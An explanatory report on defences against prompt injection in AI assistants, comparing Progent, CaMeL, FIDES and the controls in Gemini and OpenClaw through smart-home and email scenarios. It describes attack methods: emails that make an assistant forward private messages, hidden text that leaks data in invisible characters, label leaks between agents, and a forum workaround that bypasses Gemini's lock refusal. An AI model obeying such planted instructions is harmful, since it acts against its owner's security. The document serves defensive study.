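Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

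A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that everything the new policy allows was already allowed. A program called an SMT solver, which checks logical statements, makes this comparison. Progent can therefore narrow "unlock any door" to "unlock the front door" automatically. Replacing the front door with the back door needs approval, because the new policy allows something the old one didn't.

Suppose the owner asks Progent's assistant to do what the sister's text says. The first policy allows it to read the text. The policy writer then proposes adding the lock, and the solver classifies this as an expansion. The owner can set Progent to reject all expansions, accept them all or ask a person. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

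Shi and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. They used the setting that accepts every expansion of permissions, to represent a careless user, so this figure doesn't depend on the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. The first policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, but that person was presumably more attentive than an owner busy with something else.

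Progent supports permanent rules that the task policies can't override, so a household could also write a few, such as one that forbids unlocking the back door.

The systems published in 2026 still base their rules on trusted information, but they differ in how they use the model. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a model writes lists of permitted tools, files and websites from the task alone, and queues doubtful actions for the user. In *ToolFence* (2026), an isolated model also specifies the order of steps and where important values may come from. *ActGov* (2026) combines the minimum permissions for the task with fixed security rules, and uses the model only to extract facts for code to check.

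### What happens when a model writes the rules

Code can enforce a policy perfectly and still allow a harmful action if the policy is too broad. Sharma and colleagues tested for this by giving each defence thousands of tool calls that the current task didn't need, with more weight on calls that could cause greater harm. This shows what the defence would allow if an attacker persuaded the assistant to make such a call, even if the assistant resisted during an ordinary test.

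The results below are for Progent and AC4A, another system in which a model writes a policy for each task. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies. The first and last rows show ideal lists that the researchers made from the correct answers.

| Policy | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Needed calls allowed, average per task | Attacks permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tools, any settings | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 |
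| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 |
| Correct tools and settings | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 |

Progent narrows its policy during a task, and the table includes only the earliest point at which the researchers offered each call. When they counted every point, Progent allowed 3.4% of calls. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, Progent didn't reduce the completion rate, while AC4A reduced it by 35 percentage points.

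The rent task shows why a gap remains. The owner asks the assistant to read the landlord's notice and adjust the payment. The correct new amount is 1,200, but Progent also allowed 12,000 and 0.01. The owner's request didn't include the amount, so a policy based on it couldn't be much more precise. The policy could use the amount in the notice, but an attacker may have altered the notice.

Model-written policies also vary from one run to the next. Across three runs with identical input, AC4A's share of unneeded calls ranged from 9.6% to 13.6%. Progent's average hardly changed, but any two of its runs disagreed on roughly 5% to 8% of individual calls. An owner could make the same request twice and get different permissions without seeing any difference in the assistant's replies.

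Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, allowed fewer of the needed calls than the larger model in all four defences tested with both. Its policies weren't consistently stricter about unneeded calls, so the loss of usefulness didn't reliably improve security.

### When one email causes another

Rules about crossing between channels don't stop an attack that uses the same channel to reach the assistant and to send data out. Meta describes a spam email containing instructions for an assistant to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The assistant needs only its email tools to do this, so banning it from starting a second agent wouldn't stop the attack.

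In a similar test, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the assistant to forward all messages about urgent security problems to an employee. Without a policy, the assistant forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every case except one, in which the user had asked the assistant to perform the tasks in urgent emails, so forwarding the messages was arguably part of the request.

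One SEAgent policy stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the tool that sends email. It would also stop the assistant from sending a test result to a doctor at the owner's request, if the tool that fetched the result were labeled as highly sensitive and personal. Restricting the recipient is less disruptive, but it doesn't control what the message contains. In Shi and colleagues' main example, Progent lets the assistant post a summary of recent emails only to the owner's Slack account, but doesn't restrict the wording. A hostile email couldn't change where the summary goes, but it might still lead the assistant to include a false warning.

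Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks on text from Progent's scope, along with attacks that use only the permissions the task needs, such as persuading an assistant to favour one product among several valid choices. An assistant that answers emails needs permission to send them, so a hostile sender can try to influence the reply without extra permissions.

### Channels against actions

A household could settle many ordinary cases in advance with a small table. The least trusted text in the context when the model requests an action determines which row applies.

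| Least trusted text in the context | Read aloud | Send a message or email | Open a link | Change heating or lights | Unlock a door or start a camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's request only | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| Text from a saved contact | Allow | Ask | Ask | Ask | Refuse |
| Text from an unknown number | Allow | Ask | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Email or calendar invitation | Allow | Ask | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

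The second column covers misuse within a channel, since one email can't trigger another without the owner's approval. The drawback is that owners must also approve replies they dictate themselves.

When the sister at the door texts, the assistant reads her message but refuses to unlock. The owner can then give the order in a new conversation and confirm it. Changing "refuse" to "ask" in that cell would be quicker, but anyone who could forge the sister's number could then make the assistant ask the owner about unlocking the door at a busy moment.

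The distinction between saved contacts and unknown numbers is only as reliable as the check on the sender's identity. A cautious household could apply the stricter permissions to both, but the assistant would then refuse a partner's request to turn on the heating.

A new conversation is needed because the software judges the whole context by its least trusted part. If the owner says "unlock the front door" after hearing the text, the software still applies the sister's row, even though the owner specified both the door and the action. To apply the owner's row safely, the software would have to identify where that instruction came from.

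## Can a system track where each instruction came from?

If an assistant reads out a text from the owner's sister and the owner then tells it to unlock the door, a rule that trusts the whole context only as much as its least trusted part will block the order. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses actions. They also record the provenance of each instruction or value, meaning where it came from, and keep that record outside the model's text. Ordinary code checks the record, so safety doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

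Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want such designs to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a consequential action once a model has read it. They think a general-purpose assistant built on current models is unlikely to meet this aim reliably, so their design patterns restrict what the assistant can do.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls after seeing only the owner's request. For example, if the owner says "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the model plans to read today's calendar and then email John Doe, leaving the body of the email blank. The software fetches the calendar only after the plan is set, so an instruction planted in an event title arrives too late to add a step or change the address. The calendar attack on Gemini had to add a step, because nobody had asked to open the window.

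But the email's body still comes from the calendar, so the attacker can put anything in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the owner asks the assistant to reply to the attacker's email. Hidden text in that email could get the assistant to search for extra sensitive information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters. The plan already includes a search and a reply, so neither step looks out of place.

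The researchers argue that an email and calendar assistant loses little under this pattern, because outside data should rarely determine which actions it takes. The plan does need some flexibility, since a request like "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation" requires an unknown number of emails to people the assistant has yet to identify. Another of their sample requests, to reply with whatever information the sender wants, fits the pattern less well because the sender decides what the assistant looks for, even though the steps are fixed.

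### A second model that can't act

The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, keeps untrusted text away from the model that can call tools. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools processes the untrusted text. Ordinary software between them stores the quarantined model's output as variables. For example, the privileged model could have the quarantined model extract an email address from a message, then call the email tool with that variable as the recipient. The software fills in the address when it makes the call, so the privileged model never receives it.

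An attacker can still manipulate the quarantined model. If that model drafts a reply for the owner, planted text may change the draft or add instructions aimed at the recipient's assistant. The privileged model can't detect this because it handles the draft without reading it.

### CaMeL turns the request into a program

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere combined these ideas in CaMeL, published in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

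1. The planning model receives the owner's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores tool results in variables that the planning model never reads.
3. When the program needs to understand some text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter records which earlier values each new value depends on.
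5. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the arguments and their records, and the interpreter makes the call only if the policy permits it.

The first three steps provide what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, meaning that the system runs only a program fixed by trusted information. Outside data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. The policy covers attacks that fit within the program. For example, it might stop a legitimate email step from sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

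### How labels combine

FIDES, a Microsoft system, makes the record-keeping explicit. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality part can be a set R of the people allowed to read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label on both counts:

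(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here T ⊔ T = T, and any combination that includes U gives U. For a value y that depends on x₁ to xₙ, the label is

ℓ(y) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

A model's output could depend on anything in its context, so the output gets the combined label of the whole context. Costa and colleagues accept that this is often too cautious, but it means they don't need to work out which words influenced the model.

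Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the confidentiality part with an office assistant. Alex asks it to handle his unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains unreleased sales figures and has the readers {Alex, Priya}. Another, from Marco, who wants to know the figures, has the readers {Alex, Marco}. Only Alex is a reader of both emails, so a reply based on both has the readers {Alex}, and the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the assistant could send the reply.

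Before a tool call, FIDES checks the label of the decision to make the call, ℓ_f, and the labels of the arguments, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. It permits a consequential call only if

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

has integrity T. A call that sends data out also requires everyone who will receive the data to be in R. Developers can apply the integrity test more selectively, because each argument has its own label. A policy for sending messages could insist on a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

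### "Read me my messages"

Suppose the owner makes this request and a stranger's message contains a planted order to unlock the door. An assistant that only tracks labels starts with the owner's request, labelled T. The message tool returns the stranger's text, labelled U, and the context's label becomes T ⊔ U = U. If the model obeys the planted order, its unlock call is labelled U and the check blocks it. But if the owner asks the assistant to unlock the door a minute later, that call is also labelled U, so the check blocks it too.

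FIDES can avoid this. Before adding a tool result to the context, it checks whether the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The stranger's text would, so FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The context's label stays T. The planner can pass the variable to the speech software, which reads the text aloud. When the owner then says "unlock the front door", the label is T ⊔ T = T, and FIDES permits the call. A planted order triggered by "thanks" also fails, because it never entered the planner's context. This assumes that the software doesn't add the spoken words to that context afterwards, as an ordinary assistant would.

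CaMeL blocks the planted instruction without needing a label. Its program for this request fetches the messages and reads them aloud. The program contains no unlock call, so nothing in a message can trigger one.

### "Do what Anna's text asks"

CaMeL has the same difficulty with this request as Conseca: the planner has to write its program before anyone has read the text. It could offer a menu of actions, as in this simplified example:

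```
text = latest_message("Anna")
choice = quarantined_model(text, ["heating", "front door", "neither"])
if choice == "heating":
    turn_on("heating")
if choice == "front door":
    unlock("front door")
```

The program has control-flow integrity because the text can only select a branch that already exists. But whoever wrote the text can still get the door opened, and preventing this depends on the labels. The variable `choice` has the label U because it comes from the text, while the argument "front door" has the label T because it comes from the planner's own program. Checking only the argument would therefore allow the call. To block the call, the decision to make it must inherit the label of `choice`, giving U ⊔ T = U. CaMeL tracks this indirect influence in its strict mode but not in its normal mode, according to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026).

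Costa and colleagues suggest a way to allow some requests like this. They add a data type to the label, because a yes-or-no answer can carry far less information than free text. In their example, a quarantined model outputs only whether an email asks for a meeting. The planner receives that one bit, and the policy lets it create a calendar event even though the bit is untrusted. This works well for a calendar, where a false answer creates an unwanted event, but if one bit could unlock a front door, an attacker would only need to control that bit to get in.

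A strict policy therefore refuses Anna's request, which protects the owner from a forged text but leaves her outside if she really sent it.

### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's office work, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against a basic assistant. FIDES without policy checks reduced this to 21. With the checks, the benchmark counted three successes, but the researchers judged that none was a real violation.

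They got the zero using labels fitted to the benchmark's attacks, because they treated a data field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A vendor would have to label fields without knowing where attacks will appear.

FIDES with checks completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four sets. The researchers compare this with 42% for the basic assistant under the same kind of checks. An owner would probably care about the comparison with the basic assistant without checks, which completed 84%. With a more capable model, OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the checked basic assistant grew from 8 points to 16.

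In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and compared it with their own system, Randori. They also report results for *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a design that lets the model that reads untrusted text call tools but uses labels to restrict those calls.

| System | Tasks and model | Completed without checks | Completed with checks | Attacks that succeeded with checks |
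|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | All four sets, GPT-4o | 60.6% | 50.0% | 0 |
| CaMeL | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 runs |
| CaMeL | Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0 of 357 runs |
| Language-Based Agent Control | Slack | 71.4% | 38.1% | 0 of 105 |
| Randori | Banking, GPT-5.2 | Always on | 75.0% | 2 of 432 runs |

The rows come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The banking set has only 16 tasks, and its margins of error are about 20 points or more either way. Even so, every system tested both with and without the checks completed fewer tasks with them.

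CaMeL's checks added surprisingly little security on this benchmark. Without them, attacks succeeded in only five of 622 completed runs. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that the program for the task would never contain. Fixing the plan in advance stops nearly all of these attacks without any labels. Labels matter more when an attacker changes a value instead of adding a step. In the *Agent Data Injection Attacks* tests, fake formatting led CaMeL's quarantined model to extract the wrong values, and a quarter of attacks succeeded with the checks off.

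A fixed plan should limit an email assistant less than a banking one. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of the office tasks require steps that depend on what the assistant reads, compared with about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. This supports the view that fixed plans suit email and calendars. Household messages may be closer to the banking tasks, since people often text to ask for something.

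### Where labels get lost

A label only protects the owner if it stays with the data, and researchers found several places where CaMeL lost the label. *Agent Data Injection Attacks* reports that turning on CaMeL's normal checks barely helped, because values that the quarantined model extracted came back without their untrusted labels. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer text made the whole text trusted.

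They also found a subtler leak. CaMeL updates a variable's label when the program changes the variable, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Suppose a program changes a public variable from "yes" to "no" only when the bank balance is low. An unchanged "yes" then reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL still labels the variable public. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that its label rules prevent this type of flaw.

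A system can also lose track of an instruction's source when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL separately. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database passed harmlessly through the first two agents as a variable. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, and its planner added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

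This matters for any assistant organised like Gemini. If the orchestrator puts Anna's text into a request to the home agent, that agent will treat her words as instructions, even if both agents are secure on their own. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending the instruction and the data separately. The notification agent's planner can read "send the attached summary to Julie" but not the summary. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Attacks on the benchmark therefore rarely got through the gap between separate CaMeL agents, although an attacker could look for it deliberately. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

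Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers building agents. Microsoft also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and on labels for data from GitHub's own server. These labels are coarse, since they treat all content from public repositories as untrusted and all content from private ones as trusted.

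In Agent Framework, a tool counts as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Microsoft is asking users whether to reverse this default. In a home assistant, one unlabelled notification tool would undo the protection, because the assistant would trust every stranger's text as much as the owner's request. If the default were reversed, the assistant would refuse some requests unnecessarily until someone labelled the tool.

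### When the owner lets a message decide

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the assistant to read a file and make the payment described in it. The assistant did as asked, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. Garby and colleagues consider this out of scope for label tracking, and CaMeL's designers also exclude such cases from the attacks they aim to stop.

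Asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planner once wrote a loop that could call any of its tools based on the file's contents. With the checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose which tools to call, which the fixed plan was meant to prevent. A request like "Do what Anna's text asks" could lead the planner to write the same kind of program.

Vague requests are risky for other defences too. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapt to each one. They sorted requests into those that specify everything, those that name the action but take details from outside content, and those that let that content determine the action itself. Attacks succeeded much more often on the last group. Ma and colleagues point out that people seldom give an assistant every detail.

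Endorsement is one of several proposed ways to handle delegation. In Randori, it is an explicit step in the program that marks an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use. The planner sets endorsements before any outside data arrives, so nothing in a message can add one. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the payment attack but also failed at legitimate tasks that involved acting on a file.

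*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) bases endorsement on independent evidence. For example, the software might check a recipient against the user's contact book. An attacker could then make the check fail, but couldn't get an address of their choice approved. If a request is too vague, the system asks the user to be more specific. A contact book can confirm that Anna's number belongs to her, but it doesn't record whether she is allowed to open the door.

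*AIRGuard* (2026) therefore records authority separately from the source of information. Each grant of authority names who issued it, who holds it and when it expires. A web page or tool result can't issue a grant, and a single step can narrow the authority for the task but not widen it. Under such a scheme, the owner could let Anna's texts control the heating for the next hour but not the lock.

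The owner can also give an instruction that takes only a number from the message, such as "Set the heating to the temperature in Anna's text." The planner can then write a program that accepts only values between 15 and 22 degrees and contains no call to the lock. A forged text could still set the wrong temperature within that range, but it couldn't unlock the door.

These proposals still lack strong evidence. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with people other than their user, found no control shown to reliably stop assistants from taking consequential actions based on invalid authorisation.

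### A label that names Anna

With only two integrity values, a text from Anna and a text from a stranger are both untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a version, which they didn't use in their tests, that labels data with the set of people who may have written it. Combining two values gives the result the union of their labels. If the owner asks the assistant to do what Anna's text asks, the resulting action has the label {owner} ∪ {Anna} = {owner, Anna}. A household could allow actions with that label to control the heating but require the label {owner} for the door. A stranger's text would add an unknown writer to the set, and the assistant would refuse to control either one.

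Tracking is most vulnerable when the software first writes the label {Anna}. If it copies the name from a text with a forged number, every later step will preserve the false label. Costa and colleagues mention that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses through DMARC, but their experiments didn't use this. FIDES couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones, so it failed a task that required finding a genuine password-reset link.

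*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) recommends joining the two systems so that the result of a sender check stays with the message and later rules can use it. A text would then carry a label such as "Anna's number, not verified", and the policy could treat its writer as unknown. That would rule out trusting any ordinary text with anything important, because ordinary texts have no signature for the phone to check. If Anna forwarded a stranger's words, the software would also have to record the stranger as a possible writer.

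### A false summary needs no tool

Provenance tracking doesn't protect an owner who believes a false summary. If the quarantined model falsely reports that Anna needs the door open and the owner gives the order, the order is labeled T and passes every check.

Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default and don't count attacks that only change text, but they note that a developer could also check replies. A rule against untrusted replies would stop an assistant from reading messages aloud, because all the messages are untrusted. Microsoft also suggests that approval prompts could show where untrusted data came from. An owner who sees "unknown number" next to a request could then stop it, but only if the assistant asks for approval, and it might not ask before following a trusted order to unlock the door.

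Another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' patterns, map-reduce, fits this problem better, although they don't apply it to messages. A separate model call handles each document, so a malicious document can't affect how the assistant treats the others. An assistant could summarise each notification in its own call, and ordinary code could announce the sender's name from the phone's own record before each summary. The planted text in SafeBreach's blind attack then couldn't use another contact's name, because the model would see no other notifications in that call.

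The attacker could still write "this is Anna, I'm on a friend's phone". The assistant would announce an unknown number and then read the message out, and the owner would have to decide whether to believe it.

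## Which of these limits do current assistants enforce?

According to their makers' documentation as of October 2026, Gemini and OpenClaw mostly rely on simpler limits than provenance tracking. They refuse some actions, ask before taking others and let the owner disconnect a tool. OpenClaw also checks who sent a message before the model receives it. It puts markers around text extracted from attached files to show that the text came from outside, but these work only if the model treats the text accordingly.

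Google's rules depend on which version of Gemini the owner uses. The Gemini app runs on the phone. Gemini for Home, described in Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, runs on speakers and displays. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Gemini Spark carries out longer tasks in the background for subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. Spark isn't available in the UK, Switzerland, Nigeria or the European Economic Area.

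| Assistant (October 2026) | Outside text it can read | Confirmation before acting | Locks, cameras and payments | Does the sender matter? | What the owner can switch off or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app on Android | Notifications, if the owner allows access; Gmail and other connected apps | Not documented for calls, texts or ordinary home devices | Won't unlock doors or do anything that needs a PIN; in screen automation, the owner completes payments | Not documented | Each connected app; notification access |
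| Gemini for Home | Calendar and other linked services | Not documented | A manager can limit searches of camera history to recognised voices; locks and payments not documented | Only the speaker's voice, for some features | Linked services; a history of commands |
| Gemini Spark | Connected apps and websites, including signed-in ones | Designed to ask before sending, buying, changing data or submitting forms | The owner may have to enter payment details; locks and cameras not documented | Not documented | Schedules; a list of steps and files; links for undoing changes |
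| OpenClaw | Messages from approved senders on most channels; whatever its tools fetch | Recommended for personal messages | Camera works only while the app is in the foreground; locks and payments not documented | Yes, for who may start a request | Senders, groups and tools; a security audit |
| Alexa+, Siri, ChatGPT with connected accounts, Windows agents | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

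Gemini may still require confirmation where its behavior is listed as "not documented". In June 2025 Google stated that it had extended confirmations to risky actions, including control of devices. But its help pages on calls, texts and home devices don't list which requests need confirmation, so an owner can't tell from them whether Gemini would require it before turning on the boiler just after reading out a stranger's message.

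### Gemini and the front door

Google's rule that an assistant must ask for a PIN before unlocking a door comes from a Google guide for Google Assistant, Gemini's predecessor. The Gemini app can't complete actions that require a PIN. When asked to unlock a door, it opens or links to the Google Home app, according to Google.

For an owner worried about planted instructions, this refusal is stricter than a PIN, because there are no digits to overhear or extract. It's unclear whether Google chose it for that reason. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a Google community specialist told ElPell that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security. Nuki, which makes smart locks, instead describes a limitation that came with the switch to Gemini. It says owners can no longer unlock or lock their doors by voice, although the same Nuki page still lists a voice command for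 locking. Google's guide requires a PIN only for unlocking, so a missing feature would explain the loss of locking better than a security policy would.

Some locks open with a tap in the Google Home app. Others need a passcode, but Google says the owner can save it on the phone for "one-tap unlock". Nobody can press the unlock button by sending a text message, but anyone holding the unlocked phone may be able to.

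The same app offers a better way to let in a sister who keeps forgetting her key. The owner can give her a separate passcode, limit it to chosen dates, and get a notification when she uses it. Without a schedule, a guest's code works at all times. These controls are more precise than any that Google documents for Gemini, which has no setting for whose messages may lead to an action.

Gemini's refusal covers only devices that Google treats as security devices. Gemini can still open curtains, blinds and shutters, and the researchers raised motorised shutters in the Tel Aviv flat. Google warns that home controls are for convenience and that owners shouldn't rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop could injure someone, yet Gemini can control heaters. Connecting Google Home also gives Gemini access to devices that the owner adds later, so someone who connects it to control a lamp may not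 be asked again when they install a heater.

Some owners miss being able to unlock their doors by giving Google a PIN. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a post on the forum of the device maker Wyze, Joe describes how he used to do this from his car. A workaround suggested in the thread is to connect the lock to an automation that opens it whenever a spare smart plug turns on. Gemini can switch on plugs without a PIN, so this would remove the protection entirely, and a planted instruction that could turn on a lamp could also open the door.

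This forum thread is an example of what OpenAI warned about, a control awkward enough that people work around it, though one thread doesn't show how many people do this. The community specialist suggested switching the watch back to Google Assistant, which still supported security actions there, but a home that has switched its speakers to Gemini for Home can't go back.

These complaints are also the closest thing to outside evidence that the lock rule holds, but they show only that Gemini refuses legitimate requests. No published test appears to have tried to bypass the current rule with planted text. The most direct outside test of Gemini's confirmations is still SafeBreach's from 2025, which bypassed them before Google's November fix.

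### Control from a locked phone

What Gemini can do on a locked phone depends on several settings. With "Use Gemini without unlocking" on, it can set timers, answer general questions and control most smart devices, including a thermostat, according to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*. A second setting lets it make calls and send texts. For Gemini to read and reply to notifications, the owner must turn on both of these settings and Android's "Sensitive notifications" setting, according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*. Gemini can read the calendar only after the owner unlocks the phone.

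These rules mainly protect the owner's privacy from someone who picks up the phone, but they also affect what a remote attacker can do. Text that an attacker plants in a calendar title can't reach the assistant through a calendar request until the owner unlocks the phone, which would at least delay the attack. If the owner has turned on all three switches, perhaps to hear messages while driving, the assistant can read a planted notification, send texts and operate the heating while the phone is locked. Google's instructions mention no restriction on using these abilities together.

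An owner who wants to hear messages without exposing the heating could leave the phone's lock settings alone and turn off "Keep Activity". This setting controls whether Google saves the owner's activity, but Gemini can't connect to Google Home without it. Gemini can still read notifications because Utilities keeps working. A notification then can't affect the boiler through Google Home, but the owner also loses most other connected apps and voice control of the boiler through Gemini.

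### Sending without reading

Gemini's Messages connection can send texts but not read them. This limit doesn't keep strangers' messages separate from the ability to send, because Gemini's notification tool, Utilities, can do both. The tools also differ on group chats. Google says the Messages connection can't handle them, but its instructions for Utilities include replying to a message from a group.

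Calls have a similar gap. Google says the Gemini app may still perform actions that the Phone connection doesn't support, with help from Google Assistant, even when the owner has disconnected the apps. An owner therefore learns little about what the whole assistant can do from a list of one connection's limits. For example, disconnecting Messages doesn't stop incoming texts from reaching Gemini through notifications.

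Screen automation, in which Gemini operates another app by tapping its screen, has firmer boundaries. Google runs the app in a separate virtual window, and the task starts only when the owner gives a command. The owner can choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". Google says Gemini may hand control back for passwords and the final step of a transaction, and that it "aims to ask" before messaging a driver or changing a delivery address. Google still holds the owner responsible for mistakes, including unexpected purchases. It calls monitoring the most important protection, although the feature is designed to work in the background after the owner closes the chat.

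### Tasks that start on their own

Gemini Spark makes supervision harder because it can act when the owner isn't there. The owner can schedule a task for a set time or have it triggered by something like a flight delay. Spark can search and forward email, accept invitations and cancel calendar events. It can also use websites where the owner is already signed in.

Spark has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so under that rule it would need human approval or another reliable check. Google designs Spark to ask before it sends anything, makes a purchase or changes data, and before each task that involves browsing the web. But Google warns that if a schedule runs while the owner is offline, they may be unable to stop an unintended action. It advises against scheduling sensitive tasks and says its safeguards don't guarantee protection.

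Spark shows its planned steps and the files it has read or changed, so the owner can check them afterwards. It also provides links for undoing changes in services such as Calendar, but these can't reverse the effects of an email someone has already read. Turning Spark off pauses its schedules without deleting them, and turning it back on automatically resumes them, including any that an attacker might have added.

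### One speaker, several people

Gemini for Home becomes available to everyone in the house as soon as someone switches to it. On the most expensive plan, people can ask it about footage from their cameras, for example whether a package has arrived. A household manager can limit these searches to people whose voices the speaker recognises, or open them to guests and children. Google doesn't state which is the default. If guests can search, a visitor could ask "What happened in my home today?" and learn when the house is usually empty.

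This is one of the few Google settings that depend on who is making the request. It relies on voice recognition, which a recording may fool. It also checks only the speaker, so if the assistant reads a calendar entry during a request from a recognised voice, the setting doesn't identify who wrote the entry.

### OpenClaw's advice to owners

OpenClaw leaves many of these choices to the owner, and its developers are fairly blunt about the risks. They don't recommend giving it full autonomy over personal messages. They suggest having the agent write drafts for the owner to approve and giving it its own phone number and email account. A fooled agent could still send an embarrassing message, but it wouldn't come from the owner's number.

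They also suggest a separate "reader" agent, with no tools or only read access, to summarise web pages and other outside text. This resembles the quarantined model in the dual LLM pattern. But if the main agent, which has the tools, reads the summary itself instead of handling it as a variable, it may still receive an instruction planted in the original text.

OpenClaw describes its defaults as conservative. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. The container images, which are ready-made packages for installing it, also accept connections from other machines and require authentication. An audit command checks whether the owner's settings have drifted from the safe ones. It can't show that the code behind a setting works. For example, the allowlists that matched display names would have looked correct in the settings file.

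### When one app's agent calls another app

In the calendar study, Gemini started a video call by opening a link, and Zoom could not detect that a stranger had supplied it. Google is developing a more controlled way for agents to use Android apps. Google's *android.app.appfunctions* defines an app function as a specific action, such as creating a note, that an app offers to "trusted, system-privileged" agents. The app's developer decides which actions to offer. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares app functions to tools in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services.

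Google says an agent needs a special permission to run another app's functions. *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* (2025), a change to Android's source code by MingWei, also requires the caller to be a valid agent before it can see certain records protected by that permission. The setting's name in the code refers to an allowlist of agents. Google also says users can restrict or block an agent's access in the system settings.

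These rules should stop a flashlight app from running functions in a banking app. They don't solve the confused deputy problem, because they check only which app is calling. If a stranger's notification caused Gemini to call a banking function, the call would still come from Gemini, which has valid permission. The banking app could ask for confirmation, but it would need to ask the owner directly and write its own description of the payment.

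App functions are still experimental, and in May 2026 only trusted testers could use them with Gemini. Some owners already have screen automation, which requires no work from the app's developer (Google, 2026). Gemini can therefore operate the screens of apps Google supports even if their developers haven't offered any functions.

### Official work on agent identity

The US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). It asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agent identity by 2 April. National Law Review suggests the initiative may become the most consequential federal one yet for autonomous AI systems.

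Work on agent identity is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft concept for a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example designs for businesses from existing standards and commercial products. NIST (2026) asked which standards and technologies organisations use to identify agents and control their access. It also asked about audits, non-repudiation (evidence that prevents someone from later denying an action) and controls against prompt injection. These questions were requests for comment and placed no requirements on vendors.

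The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November. Galluzzo, who helped write the paper, describes the demonstration project as "planned". The project is meant to show how to identify and authenticate AI agents and authorise what they do.

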